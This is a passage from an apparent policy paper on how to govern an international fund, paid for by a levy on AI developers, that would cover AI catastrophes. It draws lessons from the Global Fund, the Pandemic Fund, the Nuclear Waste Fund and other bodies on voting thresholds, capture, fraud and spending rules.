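Asteroid defence gives a role both to states that can help prevent an impact and to states that could be hit. Rhodes and Kemp describe a planning group open only to states that can contribute to space missions, alongside a United Nations committee that any member state can join. They find few complaints about fairness so far. But the asteroid planners mostly share data, whereas an AI pool would have to divide money, which causes more disputes.

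### Two boards that split the votes

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives donors and recipients equal voting power on its board. Under its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022), the board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. One group has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The other has seven for developing countries, two for charities and one for people living with the diseases. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the trustee attend but cannot vote.

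Members try to agree without voting. If they fail, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of a group are present, seven must vote in favour, so four members of either group can block a motion. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* explains that this design was meant to put those who provide most of the money on an equal footing with those who run the programmes.

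This balance makes it hard to admit new members. Garmaise reports in *Non-Voting Seat for New Public Donors Created on Global Fund Board* that the board struggled to make room for new donor governments. As a stopgap, it gave them a shared non-voting seat previously reserved for a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland. An AI pool would have the same difficulty whenever another country produced a frontier developer.

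The company seat can also create a conflict of interest. Its current holder runs an anti-malaria organisation, but according to the Global Fund's *Members*, his alternate is a policy executive at Merck, which sells HIV medicines.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. Its *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022) divides the board's 21 votes among donor governments (nine), countries that could receive money (nine), civil society (two), and foundations and other non-government donors (one). As at the Global Fund, a contested decision needs two-thirds of both the donors' side and the recipients' side, so four members of either side can block it.

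A formula decides which donor governments get a seat to themselves:

1. The fund adds up what donor governments have given and divides the total by nine. Any government that gave more than the result gets its own seat.
2. It divides what the others gave by the number of seats left and applies the same test again.
3. When nobody else passes, the remaining governments form groups and share the last seats.

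Suppose an AI pool used this formula for a $1 billion levy, with payments counted by the developer's home country, and American developers paid $800 million. The first threshold would be $111 million, so the United States would get a seat. If no other country passed that threshold, the remaining $200 million would be divided by the eight remaining seats, giving a new threshold of $25 million. A country whose developers paid $30 million would then also get a seat. Because no government can hold two seats, both countries would have one vote.

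Critics thought the Pandemic Fund's early plans gave donors too much power. During negotiations, Clark and Pradhan's *Here we go again* (2022) asked whether poorer countries and civil society would get an equal voice with full voting rights. According to Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right*, the fund changed its design to give recipient governments as many votes as donor governments. The paper criticises the fund for reserving only two of the 21 votes for civil society. Civil society groups had just four days to nominate their members, according to the same organisation's *A Scoping Review of Governance Challenges in International Health* (2022), which also records calls for WHO to have a vote. A WHO official chairs the fund's expert panel instead.

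These seats are valuable because the board turns down most requests. Applicants to the first round asked for over $7 billion, about 24 times the money available, according to T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20 governments.

### The UN's proposed fund for AI

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI, a group of 39 officials, academics and company executives, recommended a global AI fund with independent governance. The fund would receive money and equipment from governments and companies, but the plan has not reached the stage of choosing a board. It was meant to help poorer countries use AI rather than to cover catastrophes, though it would have faced the same question of who decides.

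Governments responded that September by asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for voluntary ways to pay for such work. He submitted his report in July 2025, and the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* marks that milestone as completed, though it required only a report. In February 2026 he asked for $3 billion, which he described as less than one percent of a single technology company's yearly revenue, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. The one percent levy in the earlier example would raise that much in two years.

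In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres "has called for". Slodkowski's *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (2026) reports that he leaves office on 31 December and that Washington has slashed its funding for the UN. President Trump told the same assembly that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His speech makes an American contribution unlikely, even though the fund would pay for training and computers and would not control AI.

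The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency have moved faster with a narrower effort. In October 2026 they were starting to carry out their own AI financing initiative, beginning with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The founders of a catastrophe pool might likewise do better to start with willing governments and leave seats open for the rest.

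### Who can block a decision?

Suppose an AI pool had a board of 20, like the Global Fund's. Ten seats belong to the paying side, which consists of governments that collect the levy and one representative of the developers. The other ten belong to exposed countries and civil society. If everyone attends and votes, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Votes needed | Fewest members who can block | Most support a motion can have and still fail |
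|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 of 20 | 10 | 10 votes |
| Two-thirds | 14 of 20 | 7 | 13 votes |
| Majority of each side | 6 of 10 on both sides | 5 on one side | 15 votes |
| Two-thirds of each side | 7 of 10 on both sides | 4 on one side | 16 votes |

Under a simple majority, the exposed countries' side could spend the levy as it liked by winning over one member of the paying side. Developers' home states would be unlikely to agree to that. The Global Fund's rule, in the last row, protects both sides, but a motion can fail with 16 of the 20 members in favour. Requiring a majority of each side would be a reasonable compromise for ordinary grants, because it still protects both sides and makes motions harder to block than under the Global Fund's rule.

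The Global Fund sets its voting threshold by the number of members present, so a member who stays and abstains has the same effect as one who votes no. If that member leaves, nine remain on that side and six votes are enough to pass a motion.

The United States and China would have one seat each, and neither could block a decision alone under any of these rules. If both sat on the paying side and voted together, they would need eight allies to block a decision under a simple majority, five under a two-thirds majority, and only two from their own side under the Global Fund's rule. China often presents itself as a developing country, so it could instead sit with the exposed countries. Each would then need three allies on its own side to block a decision under the Global Fund's rule.

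The United States and China already accept limited power on similar boards. The United States has its own seat at both health funds, while China shares one with Saudi Arabia at the Pandemic Fund, according to the fund's *Governing Board*. But each government chose how much to give those funds, so a compulsory levy on its companies is a bigger request.

American power over an AI pool would come mainly from collecting the levy rather than from board votes. In the $1 billion example, the pool would lose $800 million if Washington stopped collecting, regardless of the voting rules. The Global Fund is less exposed to this risk because American law limits US contributions to a third of the total. An AI pool with the same limit would have to give up most of its income.

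The founders could offer each home state a veto over the rate its own companies pay, but not over who receives relief. Under the Global Fund's bylaws, when members decide without a meeting, a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object. A catastrophe pool could apply the same threshold to paying relief, so that once experts had certified a disaster, the money would go out unless four members of each group objected. Neither the United States nor China could then block relief to the other with only its own group's votes.

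### Money that nobody can spend

Even a fair board is of little use if the law keeps it from spending. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to find a permanent place for the country's nuclear waste and charged nuclear power companies a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to pay for it. The industry paid about $750 million a year into the Nuclear Waste Fund.

Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the site, the state fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, but the government kept collecting the fee. Power companies and state regulators sued. The Department of Energy defended the fee with an estimate that the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus, a range the judges considered useless. In November 2013 the federal appeals court ordered the department to propose cutting the fee to zero, and collection stopped in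 May 2014.

Interest has since helped push the balance above $40 billion, and the country still has no permanent site. Taxpayers have paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government didn't take their waste as promised.

Earmarking did not prevent this. Congress still had to approve spending from the fund each year, and that spending competed with other programmes under the federal budget rules. But the fee counted as government income whether or not anyone used it for waste. The government invested the balance in its own bonds, in effect borrowing the money for other purposes.

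A catastrophe pool's relief reserve is meant to stay unspent until it is needed, so a large balance there is not a sign of failure, but money for research and preparedness is meant to be used. The law should let the board spend that money without a yearly vote in any parliament, and should automatically suspend the part of the levy that funds it if the board falls far behind its spending plan. This would address developers' legitimate complaint about paying for idle funds without requiring them to spend three years in court. Because developers might also gain from the delay, the suspension should not apply if their own lawsuits caused it.

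### Stolen money

In January 2011 the Associated Press reported that as much as two-thirds of some Global Fund grants had been lost to corruption. The evidence came from the fund's own inspector general, whose staff had found forged receipts and fake training events in several African countries. They identified about $34 million in losses, or 0.3 percent of the $13 billion the fund had paid out. Total losses were probably higher, because the investigators had examined only some of the grants.

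After the inspector general published the findings, the fund suspended grants and demanded money back, and Germany and Sweden withheld contributions. Later that year, the board cancelled a round of new grants for lack of money, although the financial crisis had also made donors less generous. The reaction to the findings may therefore have harmed patients more than the theft did.

A fund that looks hard for fraud and publishes what it finds can seem more corrupt than one that doesn't look, which tempts its board to weaken the investigators. Reporting directly to the board protects the Global Fund's inspector general from the staff the office investigates, but the board can also replace the inspector. In November 2012 it dismissed Inspector General John Parsons, citing unsatisfactory performance. Whether or not the dismissal was fair, it might make future inspectors hesitate to embarrass the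 board.

A catastrophe pool should appoint its inspector for a single long term, say seven years, with a budget fixed for the whole period. Dismissal should require a two-thirds vote on each side of the board and a published explanation. A compulsory levy would also prevent payers from withdrawing after bad publicity. The drawback is that payers could not threaten to withhold money, which is one of the things that made the Global Fund improve its controls.

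### Officials too close to the payers

Companies that pay a levy can capture the body that charges them, meaning they come to control it, without bribing anyone or holding a seat on its board. The US Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars a year from companies that extracted oil and gas from federal land and waters, and it also checked that they drilled safely offshore. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's revenue programmes had accepted gifts from oil companies. After BP's 2010 oil spill, the government broke the agency up and gave leasing, safety and revenue to separate bodies.

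The same separation would suit AI. The office that collects the levy should not judge whether a developer's models are safe, because its staff need the company's cooperation every year and may be reluctant to spoil the relationship. Officials should also have to wait, perhaps two years, before taking a job with a developer.

The developers' seat on the paying side should probably carry no vote. Developers would still share their knowledge with the board, and a government seat could replace theirs in the vote count. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests similar limits for groups that would respond to warnings about dangerous AI. Staff from AI companies could rotate through these groups under recusal rules, but each group should be independent of the company whose report it is handling.

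This doesn't stop a developer from working through its home government, which may want the same things. Under the Global Fund's rule, four votes are enough to block a motion, so a company that persuaded four governments could block one without having a seat. That is another reason to prefer approving research grants by a majority of each side.

### When a fund needs the industry to grow

Even an honest fund can have a financial interest in protecting the companies that pay into it. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits by states seeking the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies promised the states yearly payments, which fall when cigarette sales fall. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the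 states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, who had good reason to protect their budgets, then asked the judge to accept a smaller bond from the company their states had once sued.

An AI pool would be in a similar position. If developers paused their riskiest products and their combined revenue fell from $150 billion to $120 billion, a one percent levy would raise $300 million less. The pool's staff, grant recipients and member governments would all have a reason to want a short pause.

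The pool can avoid most of this by setting the sum it needs and letting the rate adjust, as the oil spill funds do. To raise $1.5 billion from $120 billion in revenue, the rate would rise from 1 to 1.25 percent, and the pool would lose no money from the pause. The rate would need a maximum, because a rate that kept rising in a severe slump could bankrupt the developers. It would also help if the pool owned no AI shares.

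Borrowing against future levies is harder to avoid. If governments lend the pool $100 billion after a disaster and expect developers to repay it over 30 years, those governments will want the industry to recover quickly. Japan is already in this position with TEPCO, because the company's share price partly determines how soon the state gets its money back. A safety regulator with no responsibility for collecting the debt should therefore decide whether developers can restart their models.

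### Which safeguards work?

Recusal, in which members stay out of decisions that affect their own interests, works well for individual grants. At the Pandemic Fund, a WHO official chairs the expert panel and WHO can also receive money, so the vice-chair leads the discussion of WHO's proposals. But the people who enforce recusal need to be independent. Under the Pandemic Fund's framework, the staff who flag conflicts of interest are on loan from WHO, so they may have to flag one involving their own organisation. A catastrophe pool should have conflicts flagged by people with no ties to any applicant.

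Recusal is much less useful for governments. The United States has an interest in almost everything an AI pool would do, and a board that excluded it from those decisions would soon lose US funding. Recusal also lets fewer members block a motion. Under the Global Fund's rule, if two of the ten members on one side recuse themselves, six of the remaining eight must agree, so three can block the motion instead of four. The founders should say whether the threshold changes when members recuse themselves.

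Badly written term limits can favour one side. At the Pandemic Fund, a recipient government's member may serve two years and then one more, while a donor government's member may be renewed "as needed". The difference showed in June 2025, when the board gave two more years to co-chair Chatib Basri of Indonesia, which sits with the donors, and one to co-chair Sabin Nsanzimana of Rwanda (Pandemic Fund, *Minutes*, 2025). Longer service can let donors' members learn more about how the fund works, so the limits should be the same for both sides. They matter most for chairs and inspectors, because replacing a government's member usually brings in someone with the same instructions.

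Published votes would make it harder for a government to support relief in public and block it in private. But both health funds try to decide by consensus, so there is often no vote to publish. At the Pandemic Fund, a member can record an objection without blocking a decision. The fund's committees only advise unless the board gives them the power to decide (Pandemic Fund, 2025), so the board's own record matters most. A catastrophe pool could allow private discussion, which makes compromise easier, and still publish every recorded objection within a month, with the member's name and reasons.

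Independent audit has the best record of any safeguard, since the Global Fund's own inspectors uncovered the fraud. Auditing the accounts is not enough, because a forged receipt can look normal in them. The Global Fund has both an outside auditor, who examines the accounts each year, and an inspector general. The Pandemic Fund's trustee, like the loss and damage fund's, is not responsible for how recipients use the money, so the board relies heavily on recipients' own reports. A catastrophe pool that pays for relief within days should expect some theft and set aside money for inspectors to visit afterwards. Setting aside 1 percent of a $500 million relief operation would give them $5 million.

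A minimum spending rule would prevent money from piling up unspent, as it did in the Nuclear Waste Fund, but a yearly minimum would encourage careless grants at the end of each year. If half of a levy raising $1.5 billion a year went to research and preparedness, the board could be required to commit at least 80 percent of that money over any three-year period, or $1.8 billion of $2.25 billion. The board could then still reject a weak batch of applications in one year. The rule should not apply to the relief reserve.

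An expiry date forces governments to consider whether a fund is still worth having. The Global Fund has none. The Pandemic Fund's board can approve grants only until 8 September 2030, but this is a weak check because the board, which runs the fund, can extend the date with the trustee's agreement.

A fixed end date would be dangerous for a catastrophe pool. Developers could delay payment as the date approached, and the pool could not provide relief for a disaster that struck after it closed. The research and preparedness programmes could instead expire every ten years unless both sides voted to renew them after an outside evaluation, while the relief reserve continued. If governments did close the pool, they should give the remaining money to another relief fund, because returning it to the developers would give them a reason to lobby for closure.
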